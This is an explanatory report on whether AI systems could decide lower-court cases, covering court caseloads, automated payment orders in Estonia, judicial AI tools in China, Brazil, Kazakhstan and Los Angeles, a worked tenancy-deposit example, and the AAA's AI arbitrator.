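# Can AI decide cases in the lower courts without a human judge?

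## What must a judge do, and what would it mean for an AI to decide a case?

Adjudication means deciding a dispute by finding the facts, applying the law and issuing a result that binds the parties. Most of it happens in lower courts, the courts of first instance that hear everyday cases such as unpaid bills, tenancies and minor offences. Courts have long used computers to file and schedule these cases. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in response to instructions, could also read what both sides have sent in, decide who wins and write the judgment. Whether they could do this properly depends on what a lower-court judge's job consists of.

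### The work of a lower court

The county court hears most civil cases in England and Wales. It received 1,938,000 claims in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Defendants contested 279,000 claims that year, and the court held 54,000 trials, fewer than three for every hundred new claims.

Some of the other claims end because the defendant pays or the claimant gives up. A great many end in a default judgment, a judgment for the claimant because the defendant did not respond. Of the 1.2 million judgments that the county court issued in 2025, 93% were of this kind. Where the claim is for a fixed sum, the claimant files a request, the court enters judgment, and no judge considers whether the defendant owed the money. Many of these claimants are repeat players, parties such as lenders or parking companies that appear in many cases and can adapt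 to how courts decide them. (The Ministry of Justice puts the large swings in enforcement work down to "bulk user behaviour".)

A contested small claim is closer to what most people mean by a court case. Small claims are civil claims below a set value, usually £10,000 in England, and courts hear them under a simplified procedure, often without lawyers. The parties normally try mediation first. If that fails, a judge reads the papers, questions both sides and often gives judgment on the spot. Small claims made up 9,600 of the 13,000 county court trials in the last three months of 2025, and the median wait for a small claims trial was 36 weeks. Across contested claims of all sizes that quarter, 58% of defendants had no lawyer, compared with 20% of claimants.

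Tenancy disputes involve modest sums, but the tenant may lose their home. In the first quarter of 2026, landlords filed 22,733 possession claims, which ask the court to return a property to its owner (Loc, 2026, *Landlord eviction claims rose 6% before new legislation*). Part of the judge's work is to calculate how much rent is owed and check whether the landlord gave proper notice. On some grounds, an English judge must also decide whether eviction is reasonable. This requires discretion, a judge's lawful freedom to choose among several outcomes, and a tenant's illness or a late benefit payment may decide the case. Traffic cases are criminal cases, in which the court usually has to decide whether the driver did what an officer or a camera recorded, and then set a penalty from a fixed range.

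People who want to automate adjudication usually start with cases like these, mostly for economic reasons. A dispute over £400 doesn't justify the cost of two lawyers, and barely justifies paying a judge for a morning. The cases are also numerous and similar, so one system could handle many of them. Automation has a commercial precedent too. In *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy trace online dispute resolution to the e-commerce of the 1990s, when buyers and sellers who lived far apart had no practical way to use a court. eBay built a tiered process that relied heavily on automation. Courts and tribunals later adopted online procedures for small claims and traffic cases, and then for family and eviction disputes.

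The same features are also reasons for caution. A person without a lawyer is badly placed to notice that a decision rests on a mistake, and a company with thousands of similar claims has a strong incentive to learn what wording makes a system more likely to rule in its favour. The default judgments also complicate the economic case. A system that handled nine tenths of the county court's judgments might replace hardly any judging, because nobody weighs two sides in those cases now. A machine would have to do a judge's work in the 54,000 cases that go to trial.

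### The forecast of a flood

Lower courts may have to change. In *AI and Civil Justice*, a speech given in Oxford in May, the UK Supreme Court justice Lord Briggs (2026) forecast a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized civil claims. The cost of lawyers used to keep such claims out of court, but that cost has nearly gone. Anyone with reasonable computer skills can now describe a grievance to a free or cheap LLM and get back basic legal advice and passable particulars of claim, the document that sets out a claimant's case. The document may contain errors, and a lawyer would write a better one, but it is good enough to start a case.

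An LLM can draft a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer to read it, and longer still to decide it. Ten years ago the civil courts ran a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges. The pandemic wiped that out, and Briggs doubts that taxpayers will make up the difference while the criminal courts have a worse backlog. He also rejects raising court fees to discourage claims, citing the 2017 UNISON case, in which the Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees because they kept people from bringing claims. AI that summarises files or checks drafts would speed up the work humans do, but in his view not nearly enough. The remaining option is to let AI decide cases, which Briggs considers a "democratic question" for the public to settle.

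He has some reason to worry about how slowly courts prepare. In 2016 he recommended creating a committee to write rules for online courts, and by May 2026 the committee had issued none. The first pilots under the committee's rules began only in late September and cover digital possession claims in three county courts (Hilborne, 2026, *First pilots under Online Procedure Rules go live*).

English claims are rising. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports 571,250 new claims for April to June 2026, the most in any quarter since the series began in 2009. Of these, 245,000 were for less than £500. The ministry thinks a rise in claims over parking on private land is the likely cause. Companies that file in bulk did not need chatbots to go to court, so this is not the flood that Briggs described. The Law Gazette reports that defendants contested 82,000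 claims in that quarter, 15% more than a year before, while the number of trials fell by 10% to 12,000.

American evidence fits the forecast better, although it comes from federal courts, which do not hear small claims. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving a party without a lawyer had been about 11% for years, but reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. The growth was concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, and Shah and Levy found none in more complex types, as one would expect if LLMs were doing the drafting. The cases also created more work. TechSpot reported that by 2025 the filings and orders they generated in their first 180 days were 158% above the average from before AI spread. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found nearly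 the same rise in a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, and estimated that AI had helped to write 13.9% of recent complaints that did not use a standard form.

None of this proves that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* makes that objection to Shah and Levy, and so does Jason Tashea of America's National Center for State Courts. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Tashea points to rising consumer debt and to a similar increase of nearly 13% in filings by people without lawyers between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. The objection is fair, but the comparison is weak, because the number of these filings rose by 13% over six years in the earlier period, whereas their share of all cases has recently risen by about half. Hardship could explain part of the recent increase, and AI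 could still explain much of it.

Another version of the same research, *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), found that complaints with signs of AI drafting won no more often than others and that courts were more likely to dismiss them. Courts must still read each one. Judge Paquette of the Superior Court of Quebec told Canadian Lawyer, for *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*, that people without lawyers now submit longer documents, often polished but with little substance, and that the effect on judges' time is already clear. Courts can therefore come under the strain that Briggs predicts even where the number of cases hardly changes.

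### An AI that prepared a case

A claim decided in London in June 2026 illustrates both the promise and the strain of using AI in litigation, and press coverage of it is easy to misread. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, said that a hospitality business owed her £7,000 in fees. She used Garfield AI, a law firm that offers an AI litigation assistant for debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for England and Wales had approved it as the first purely AI-based firm to provide regulated legal services there. According to Legal Era, the approval came with limits: the system takes no step without the client's approval, it cannot propose case law, and named solicitors are responsible for the firm's standards.

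Taquidir used the software for everything up to the trial. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* lists the letter before claim, the particulars of claim, the response to the defendant's counterclaim, four witness statements and the bundle of documents for the hearing. She paid about £400 in AI fees, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*. A human barrister, Dominic Li, then argued the case and questioned witnesses at Wandsworth County Court against an opposing barrister. After a three-hour hearing, a human judge took time to consider the case, then awarded her the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

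So Garfield AI worked for one of the parties and did not decide the case. Its founder, Philip Young, said, "AI did not replace the judge, the barrister or the legal system." According to Li, the outcome depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were. Such disputes are decided largely by whose account the judge believes, and this judge made up their mind about that after hearing the witnesses questioned. It is hard to tell how much good paperwork helped, because the judgment is unpublished, as the Law Gazette noted, and the praise for the software comes from the winning side.

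Young also told Legal Futures that without Garfield the case would not have existed, since Taquidir could not afford lawyers. For her that is access to justice, but £400 of software also created a three-hour hearing and a judgment for the court to write. Garfield's users have started more than 600 claims, but most of the disputes settled before trial, so the added work for the courts has been small so far.

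### Three duties of a judge

If courts did use AI to decide AI-written claims, the decisions would have to meet the standards people expect of a judge. Three of a judge's duties matter most.

Impartial evaluation means that the person deciding has no stake in the result, favours neither party, and weighs what each of them puts forward. A coin toss would not meet this duty, because nobody would have weighed anything. The duty includes hearing both sides, so each party must be able to see and answer the material against them. This protects people from a result fixed in advance and from facts they had no chance to dispute. The duty also covers material supplied by software. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution*, a survey of European, American and Chinese law, describes a 2017 Kansas case, *State v. Walls*, in which a judge used a risk assessment to help set probation conditions,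 although the defendant could not see it in full. The appeal court held that this denied him due process, because he could not challenge the assessment's accuracy.

A reasoned decision states which facts the judge found, which rule applied and how the two led to the result. The reasons can be brief, and in a small claim the judge often just speaks them at the end of the hearing. They protect the losing party, who cannot sensibly appeal without knowing why the case failed, and they let a higher court check the work. They do this only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what in fact produced the decision. (The same survey bases this duty on Article 45 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but that article covers the judgments of the human rights court in Strasbourg itself. For national courts the duty comes from the Strasbourg court's reading of Article 6, the right to a fair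 hearing.)

Accountability means that someone answers for the result. Judges seldom pay damages for their mistakes, since they are generally immune from being sued over their judgments. But a higher court can overturn the decision, a disciplinary body can act on misconduct, and the judge sits in public under his or her own name. Accountability protects the party who has suffered a mistake and gives the public some control over people with the power to take a person's home or savings. Briggs adds the judicial oath to do justice "without fear or favour, affection or ill-will", and contrasts judges with the few large companies, mainly American, that own the leading AI platforms. These companies swear no oath, and the United Kingdom does not regulate them as it does its lawyers.

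Human judges do not always fulfill these duties, and a default judgment involves little of any of them. A fair test of an AI therefore compares it with the treatment people now get in lower courts, including the long wait.

### A ladder of automation

"AI in the courts" can mean anything from a spelling checker to a system that issues binding orders. The survey of European, American and Chinese law divides these uses into assistive, procedural and fully autonomous. A finer scale helps because the uses that are hard to classify lie between assistance and autonomy.

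| Rung | What the AI does | What a human does | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical help | Sorts, summarises and schedules | Decides and writes | Human |
| Research | Finds statutes and earlier cases | Decides and writes | Human |
| Drafting | Writes up reasons for a result the judge has chosen | Decides, then edits | AI-drafted |
| Recommendation | Proposes a result | Weighs the case and decides | AI-drafted |
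| Human sign-off | Produces the result and the reasons | Approves, changes or rejects them | AI-drafted |
| Right to human review | Issues a binding decision | Looks at the case only if a party asks | Autonomous |
| Final decision | Issues a binding decision | Nothing | Autonomous |

An autonomous decision is a binding decision that a system issues without a human deciding that case, whether or not a human can review it afterwards. Only the last two rungs of the ladder meet that definition. The sophistication of the software doesn't matter, so a simple program that applies a fixed tariff and issues an order is autonomous, and even the most capable LLM is not if a judge must approve its draft. Garfield AI is not on the ladder because it acts for a party, and the ladder describes the court's side.

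Human sign-off and a right to human review both make a judge available, but they differ in what happens by default. A case that needs sign-off stops until a judge acts, whereas under a right of review the machine's decision stands until the losing party acts. That safeguard depends on the losing party, and in the lower courts many parties do not respond to claims at all. In England and Wales, more than a million people and businesses had judgment entered against them in 2025 because they did not respond to a claim.

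A judge's sign-off may not mean that a human has really decided the case. Briggs thinks it quite plausible that an AI will soon work through a whole case and write the first draft of the judgment for a judge to approve, and he doubts that the litigant would really be getting a human judge. The ladder doesn't capture this problem because it records only who has the formal power to decide. A judge with forty drafts to approve in a morning still has that power, despite having little time to consider each one.

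## Which lower courts already use AI or automation to decide cases?

Courts in several countries use software that drafts judgments for judges, and some use software that produces binding orders when a defendant does not respond. Estonia, the best-known example in press reports about robot judges, does have a heavily automated court procedure, but it is not the one those reports describe.

### Estonia's robot judge

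Reports of an Estonian "robot judge" began with Wired's *Can AI Be A Fair Judge In Court?* (March 2019), an article about Ott Velsberg, Estonia's chief data officer, and the effort to put AI into government services. Other outlets soon retold the story. According to the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog*, the justice ministry had asked Velsberg to design software that would analyse the documents in a small claim and reach a decision, which a human judge could then revise. *Estonia set to introduce 'AI judge' in small claims court* (Vasdani, 2019) put the limit for these claims at €7,000. These articles described a plan, but Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* later reported that Estonia had "developed and piloted" the software during 2019.

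Estonia was not developing an AI judge when Wired reported that it was. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading and said that no such project, "or even an ambition", had existed in the country's public sector. The ministry had two machine learning projects for the courts at the time, one that transcribed hearings and one that removed personal details from published judgments.

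The same statement may help explain the confusion, because the ministry did want to further automate one procedure, the order for payment, and thought it could become autonomous. An order for payment is a quick way to collect debts that nobody disputes.

### How an Estonian payment order works

Estonia introduced the procedure in January 2006. Creditors can use it for claims of up to €8,000, including interest and fees, and must apply electronically to a single department of Pärnu County Court. The European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* sets out the steps. The creditor briefly describes why the money is due and what evidence could prove it, but doesn't have to attach the evidence. If the application meets the formal requirements, the court sends the debtor a proposal for payment. The debtor then has 15 days to object, or 30 if the proposal was sent abroad. If the debtor neither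 pays nor objects, the court issues a payment order, which the creditor can enforce like a judgment.

Most of the procedure is automated. The ministry explained in 2022 that court officials carry it out using a system that tracks the deadlines, generates all the documents and sends them out. The officials check some details by hand, such as the debtor's address, and nobody has to sign what the system generates. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes broadly the same arrangement as of March 2026, with algorithms preparing the orders and humans checking matters such as whether the court has jurisdiction and whether the debtor received the papers. The official description of the procedure does not expressly tell the parties that a largely automatic process produces the order.

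A debtor can object without giving reasons. The claim then continues as an ordinary court case, unless the creditor has asked for it to end there. A debtor who admits part of the debt gets a payment order for that part, and the court hears the rest. A debtor who misses the deadline to object can appeal within 15 days of the order, but only on narrow grounds. These include late delivery of the papers through no fault of the debtor, a good reason for not objecting in time, and a claim that is clearly unfounded.

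So the software never has to decide who is right. In an analysis for Estonia's Supreme Court, Vutt notes that the court establishes no facts and grants the application without testing the proof. The original bill would have required courts to refuse a claim that would fail even if everything the creditor alleged were true, but lawmakers left that clause out. The outcome resembles an English default judgment with automated paperwork. On the ladder of automation, it comes closest to an autonomous decision with a right to human review, because nobody considers whether the debt exists unless the debtor asks. It falls slightly short of that because court officials still run the process.

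The department handles many cases for a country of 1.3 million people. In 2022 the ministry said it handled about half of all civil cases. Luha, in *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025*, counts 31,120 payment order matters that year and 37,538 other civil matters. Germany and Austria also largely automate their equivalent procedures, according to Kalamees, Sein and Saare (2025) in *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs*, a study of payment orders for the Estonian ministry.

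### Why Estonian courts pulled back

The 2025 total was 34.3% lower than the year before. One likely reason is that Estonian courts stopped using the procedure for payday loans. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* attributes the change to judges concluding that the procedure did not suit consumer credit. Many of the loans behind these claims broke responsible lending rules, which require a lender to check that the borrower can afford to repay. A judge in an ordinary case can ask for evidence of that check, but the payment order procedure has no stage for reviewing it.

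EU law had made this hard to defend. As Kalamees and colleagues explain, the EU's Court of Justice requires national courts to look for unfair terms in consumer contracts on their own initiative, because consumers who don't know their rights may not raise the point. In *DSK Bank*, it held that a court handling payment orders can't skip this check because of a heavy workload. Estonia's Supreme Court ruled in November 2023 that lenders must prove responsible lending even in payment order cases, and that the court must check this unprompted. Both checks are difficult in a procedure designed to grant claims without examining their merits.

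The debt collection industry objects that the change hurts the people it should protect. In ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*, Argo Virkebau, who runs the company that owns the collection agency Julius Inkasso, says that court fees in a lawsuit cost the debtor about 20 times as much. Virkebau has an obvious interest, but the objection holds for borrowers who owe the money and have no defence. The old procedure had no way to distinguish them from borrowers whose lenders broke the rules, for whom the objection doesn't hold.

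The retreat may go further, because the Court of Justice is now considering in *Kangi* whether courts must check creditworthiness in payment order procedures. EU Law Radar reports that the Court is also considering whether a court with no means of checking must disregard the national law that lets lenders bring consumer credit claims this way.

### China's smart courts

Chinese courts probably use AI more than any others, but it is harder to tell what the software decides there. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, reports that the number of cases in China has grown about thirtyfold since 1978, while the number of judges has grown only threefold. China's leaders also want to supervise ordinary judges more closely, and software helps them do this by comparing the judges' decisions.

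The most widespread tool is a search for similar cases, which the courts introduced in 2015. A judge uploads a complaint or a hearing record, and the software finds comparable judgments. It can show how courts decided those cases, suggest an outcome and draft a judgment, though the details vary by province. The search uses a public database of more than 160 million documents. But courts have not published every judgment, so the outcome that looks normal may partly reflect which ones they chose to release.

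People who mention a Chinese robot judge usually mean Hangzhou's Xiao Zhi ("Little Wisdom"). It started with simple financial disputes and now summarises the arguments, evaluates evidence and drafts documents. Ferrari and colleagues relay claims that a "robojudge" can decide e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes, and that Xiao Zhi took one case from start to finish in under 30 minutes. *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (2023), by the Estonian judge Härmand, more modestly describes an assistant that a human judge operates. In a loan case, it lists the factual questions to settle, arranges the evidence, reconstructs the timeline of the loan and formulates a judgment.

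Härmand's version is more convincing because it explains what the software does at each step. It is also compatible with the half-hour case, since a judge could get through a simple loan dispute in that time if the software had prepared everything. This would put Xiao Zhi on the human sign-off rung. But Härmand also had the impression that the judge has little room to change the system's list of questions, and the choice of questions partly determines the outcome of a loan dispute.

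The pressure to follow the software may be stronger in a newer system. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court launched FaXin, an AI model with a database of 320 million legal documents and related entries. Ferrari and colleagues report that the system alerts supervisors when a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and that the record is used in the judge's performance review. Judges can still depart from the recommendation, but they have to be willing to explain why to a superior.

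Shanghai's System 206 helps check evidence in criminal cases. Studies have found that courts use it mostly in simple, high-volume cases and that its benefits are uneven.

China's internet courts are mainly a way of holding ordinary proceedings online. The first opened in Hangzhou in 2017, and Beijing and Guangzhou followed. Parties file claims, try mediation, upload evidence and communicate with a judge through an app. According to a 2020 report, the average case in Beijing's internet court took 40 days, the average hearing lasted 37 minutes, and the parties accepted 98% of rulings without appeal. That is impressively fast compared with the wait for an English small claims trial, but it is evidence of what online hearings can do, and only weak evidence about AI. The low appeal rate does not prove that the rulings were right either, since people also give up on small claims when an appeal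 would cost more than they would win.

### Drafts for a judge to sign

Brazil's courts had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, and only about 12% of cases settle. The average judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. That leaves less than an hour for each, without counting the time spent on interim rulings on evidence and procedure.

Brazilian courts have built their own drafting tools. The state court of Rio de Janeiro has ASSIS, which connects to the court's case files and drafts decisions when a judge asks. The labour courts have ChatJT, which they trained on case law from the first instance upwards. The Superior Court of Justice uses Logos to draft rulings, and the Supreme Court's MARIA writes summaries and headnotes for the justices to edit. Many judges had already started using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on their own, often through personal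 subscriptions.

A 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice requires judges to choose the outcome themselves, so these systems are, at least formally, drafting tools. Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, was in the group that wrote the resolution, and is therefore well informed about it but not detached.

Kazakhstan has gone a little further, but in easier cases. Its "robotic assistants" prepare complete rulings in routine, uncontested matters, such as recovering child support or restricting a debtor's travel, and a judge reviews and signs them. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Kazakhstan* (2026) reports that the assistants can handle up to a quarter of a judge's workload. Judges also have a service that compares past decisions, flags anomalies and predicts outcomes.

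Kazakh courts tested a more general assistant in Astana and three regions before extending it. Silk Way TV's *Judge's digital assistant rollout nears completion in Kazakhstan* describes software that helps to structure claims, reviews case law and predicts results. Arman Mussayev, a court administration official, says it does not replace the judge and that many more cases have ended in settlement since the project began. Realistic forecasts could be helping people to compromise, but parties could also be giving in once they learn that the software predicts they will lose, and the settlement figures alone don't show which is happening.

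Other Kazakh statistics should be read with similar care. A filter called E-Soty AI checked more than 500,000 claims in the first nine months of 2025 and found claimants' errors, such as missing documents and bad arithmetic, in 15% of them. That figure doesn't measure how often the filter is wrong. In criminal cases, another tool suggests an "optimal" punishment, and prosecutors' appeals against sentences reportedly fell by 20% between 2020 and 2024. That drop doesn't necessarily mean sentencing improved, because prosecutors would also appeal less if sentences had become harsher.

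The Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, is still testing AI. In March 2026 Learned Hand announced a partnership with the court to pilot its AI software, which summarises case files, does legal research and drafts rulings. Sud.ua's *California Courts Are Testing an Artificial Intelligence System to Assist Judges* (2026) reports that the pilot covers civil cases, will cost more than $300,000 and runs until early 2027. The software links everything it produces to the original case materials and works from a closed set of legal sources, which should make its drafts easier to check than those of a general chatbot. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, says judges will make the final decisions.

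The court has nearly 600 judges and receives about 1.2 million cases a year, or about 2,000 per judge. A Brazilian judge closes a similar number, although new cases and closed cases are different measures. The Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states also use Learned Hand's technology, according to the same report. Extending it to "limited use in criminal courts" is so far only an idea on the company's website.

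### Contested facts and undefended claims

| System | Cases | What the software produces | Who decides | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's "robot judge" | Small claims up to €7,000 | Nothing, as it never existed | – | – |
| Estonian payment orders | Undefended debts up to €8,000 | Every document, including the order | Nobody, unless the debtor objects | Close to right to human review |
| Xiao Zhi, Hangzhou | Loans, online trade and similar disputes | Questions, evidence timeline, draft judgment | Probably a judge | Probably human sign-off |
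| China's similar-case search | Many kinds | Comparable cases, suggested outcome, sometimes a draft | A judge | Recommendation |
| ASSIS, Rio de Janeiro | State court cases | Draft decisions | A judge | Drafting |
| Kazakhstan's robotic assistants | Routine, uncontested matters | Complete draft rulings | A judge | Human sign-off |
| Learned Hand, Los Angeles (pilot) | Civil cases | Research, summaries, draft rulings | A judge | Research and drafting |

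No court in this group is known to let an AI settle contested facts alone, with the possible exception of Hangzhou, where the evidence is second-hand and contradictory. Some courts, such as Estonia's, issue orders without anyone deciding the merits, but only when the defendant has not objected. In Kazakhstan, a judge must still sign such orders. Outside the courts, the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator also needs a human to approve its awards.

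A contested case can also depend on fixed rules, as when a driver disputes a standard parking charge. Such cases would be the natural next ones to automate. Estonia's chief justice, Villu Kõve, suggested in 2020 that AI might handle standard matters from start to finish if they involved no discretion, with humans stepping in for disputes and appeals. Estonia's plans don't go that far. The courts' development plan for 2024–2030 foresees AI that manages simpler procedures and drafts decisions in standard cases, but it leaves final responsibility with judges. In *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a presentation by Lauri, an adviser in the ministry's courts division, even first drafts of judgments are still a "next step".

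The same presentation describes using AI to check claims before they reach a judge, including checks on responsible lending for consumer credit. This could change the payment order more than faster drafting would. Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders* reports that lenders are asking for similar checks that are clear and automatic. If courts relied on such a check to reopen the fast procedure to payday loans, software would judge whether a lender had met its legal duties in cases where the borrower had not replied and no judge had looked at the loan.

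## How does an AI system get from a claim to a decision?

Software can decide a claim by applying rules that programmers have coded, by predicting the result from past cases, or by using an LLM to read the file and write a judgment. Many systems could combine these designs, for instance by using an LLM to read the documents and ordinary code to calculate the interest. Each design needs different information and makes different mistakes. These differences are easiest to see in one small dispute.

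### A dispute over a £900 deposit

Imagine a tenant who moves out of a rented flat on 28 February 2026, after three years. The landlord keeps the whole £900 deposit, and the tenant sues to get it back. (In practice, an English tenant could usually take this to a deposit protection scheme instead of a court.)

The lease requires the tenant to leave the flat as she found it, except for fair wear and tear, the ordinary ageing of a lived-in home. It gives the landlord 14 days to return the deposit or list his deductions, but sets no penalty for being late. He sent his list on 20 March, with an invoice for £600 for a new living room carpet, £200 for repainting and £100 for cleaning. The old carpet was six years old. Photographs from the start of the tenancy show it clean, and those from the end show a dark stain under the window, scuffed walls and a greasy oven. The landlord says the tenant spilled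 something. She says that rain came in around the window and that she phoned him about it two winters ago, but he says she never called.

### Coded rules

A rule-based program starts with facts that somebody has already entered on a form, such as dates, sums and yes-or-no answers, and applies fixed conditions to them to produce a result. It would calculate from the dates that the landlord's list was six days late. It would also calculate, from the carpet's age and an assumed ten-year life, that the landlord had lost £240 of value, well short of the price of a new carpet. The same entries always produce the same result, and anyone who can read the code can trace that result to a rule. The design suits procedures based on forms and deadlines, such as Estonia's payment order.

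An entry such as "Did the tenant cause the stain?" is a problem because the landlord and the tenant will answer it differently. A rule that the landlord loses whenever the tenant denies the damage would let a tenant win by lying, however good the landlord's photographs were. A programmer can also misread the law or overlook a situation, and the program will then repeat that mistake in every case it affects.

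### Prediction from past cases

A statistical system learns from thousands of decided cases. The data on each case might include the sum in dispute, the length of the tenancy and whether the parties signed an inventory. The system finds which of these features went with which results, then gives a probability or an expected sum for a new case. It might estimate that tenants in this position recover 65% of their deposit on average, which here would be £585. That estimate could help the parties settle, but it would be a strange judgment, because the system would give the same figure whether or not rain came in through the window.

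High accuracy doesn't remove this problem. If tenants won 70 of every 100 such disputes, a program that always predicted a win for the tenant would be right 70% of the time without examining anything. It would also be wrong in every case the landlord deserved to win. *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) cites an earlier study, also led by Gandall, in which AI correctly predicted 91% of US Supreme Court outcomes, compared with as little as 75% for humans. That is an impressive forecast of what judges will do, but nobody could check it until judges had decided the cases.

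A system that predicts decisions from past cases also repeats the courts' old habits. If courts used to be too generous to landlords, the system will treat those results as normal, and after a change in the law, the old cases will lead it to wrong predictions. Criminal courts have had a related problem with software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes a 2016 ProPublica investigation, which found that such software disproportionately rated Black defendants as high risk, even after accounting for age and criminal history.

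### An LLM that reads the file

An LLM can work from the documents themselves, so nobody has to fit the dispute into a form first. Many current models can also interpret photographs. A single instruction to decide the case could produce a full judgment with reasons, but a more careful design divides the work into steps. The system extracts the claims and the sums, lists the questions that the court has to answer, matches the evidence to each question, and looks up the law. Only then does it evaluate each question and draft the judgment.

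In the deposit dispute, some of those questions need only a calculation, while others need someone or something to evaluate the evidence.

| Question | Material | Kind of step | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the landlord's list late? | Lease, two dates | Calculation | Yes, by six days |
| Does he lose his deductions because of that? | Lease, general law | Evaluation | No |
| Who caused the stain? | Photographs, two accounts | Evaluation | The tenant |
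| Are the scuffed walls fair wear and tear? | Photographs, length of tenancy | Evaluation | Yes, so £0 for repainting |
| Is £600 a reasonable price, and ten years a reasonable life, for this carpet? | Invoice, general knowledge | Evaluation | Yes |
| How much value did the carpet have left? | Price, age, expected life | Calculation | £240 |
| What is a reasonable price for the cleaning? | Invoice, photograph of the oven | Evaluation | £60 |
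| How much of the deposit must he return? | The answers above | Calculation | £600 |
| How much interest does he owe? | Sum, rate, dates | Calculation | £23.67 |

The carpet had four of its ten years left, so the landlord can deduct four tenths of £600, or £240. Cleaning adds £60, bringing the deductions to £300, so the landlord must return £600. If the court decides the case on 10 September, 180 days after the money was due, simple interest at 8% a year comes to 600 × 0.08 × 180/365, or £23.67. The tenant then receives £623.67 in total.

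If the court believes her about the window, however, the only deduction is £60 for cleaning, and with interest she receives £873.14. Almost £250 depends on a phone call that nobody recorded. The calculations also depend on earlier evaluations. If carpets of this kind last eight years rather than ten, the landlord has lost £150, not £240, though the arithmetic is correct in both cases. An English judge also has some discretion over whether to award interest and at what rate.

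A sensible designer would leave the calculations to ordinary code and use the LLM for the rest. To decide who caused the stain, the LLM could check whether the stain's shape and position fit a leak, and whether the tenant mentioned the window in any message. A small claims judge would also ask her when she rang, and ask the landlord whether he had ever repaired the window. Software could ask the same questions in writing, but only if the procedure allowed another round of evidence.

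LLMs fail less visibly than coded rules do. A rule-based program usually stops when an entry is missing, but an LLM that has overlooked the photograph of the window can still produce a fluent and complete judgment. It may also cite a hallucinated authority, such as a case or statute that doesn't exist. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches passages from a legal database and passes them to the LLM. This helps, but the system can fetch the wrong passages or miss a later ruling that changed the law. In 2024, researchers tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Westlaw that worked this way and still found significant levels of hallucination, according to Feiner. Both companies say they have improved their products since then.

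The choice of LLM can also change the result. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment by Kleros, a service that resolves disputes through panels of crowdsourced jurors. Kleros gave two LLMs 99 customer complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, along with the instructions and decision rules that the human jurors had followed. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. Claude's total was closer to the jurors' results.

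They then ran the same cases through the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8. It decided 11 of them differently, ten of them in the company's favour. In one, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. The older version ruled for the customer because Lemon had no authentication evidence linking the charge to them. The newer version also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim and hadn't.

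Kleros sells a rival way of resolving disputes, and its article recommends panels of several models, so the company has an interest in single models looking unreliable. The article also doesn't report running the same version twice, which would have shown how many decisions change by chance. But chance alone should move decisions in both directions about equally, and a split at least as uneven as ten to one would then occur only about once in 85 experiments. The burden of proof would matter just as much in the deposit dispute. A landlord who wants to keep part of a deposit normally has to prove the damage, so a version that applied this rule strictly might award the tenant £873.14 where a more lenient one awarded £623.67.

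### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The best-documented system that uses LLMs in this way is used in arbitration, which is private adjudication that the parties have agreed to. The binding decision is called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit, administers more than half a million cases a year. In November 2025, the AAA and its international division, the ICDR, launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. A typical case might be about who pays for a late delivery of steel beams.

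The American Arbitration Association (AAA) built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI division, using OpenAI's models. Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, said in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* that it consists of about 20 agents, which are programs that break down the claims, reason about them or draft the award. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) puts the training material at more than 1,500 construction awards, though a footnote in Law360 (2025) gives about 1,400 cases. The agents also use handbooks in which human arbitrators describe how they assess different parts of a case. To limit invented law, the AAA uses retrieval and confines the models to defined collections of text, according to its *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*.

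Under the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case starts only if both sides agree. The claimant pays $2,500 to file, and the other party has ten business days to accept the procedure. If that party refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and a case that already belongs with the AAA goes to ordinary arbitration. If both accept, each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and the claimant can reply. The decision may rest only on these submissions.

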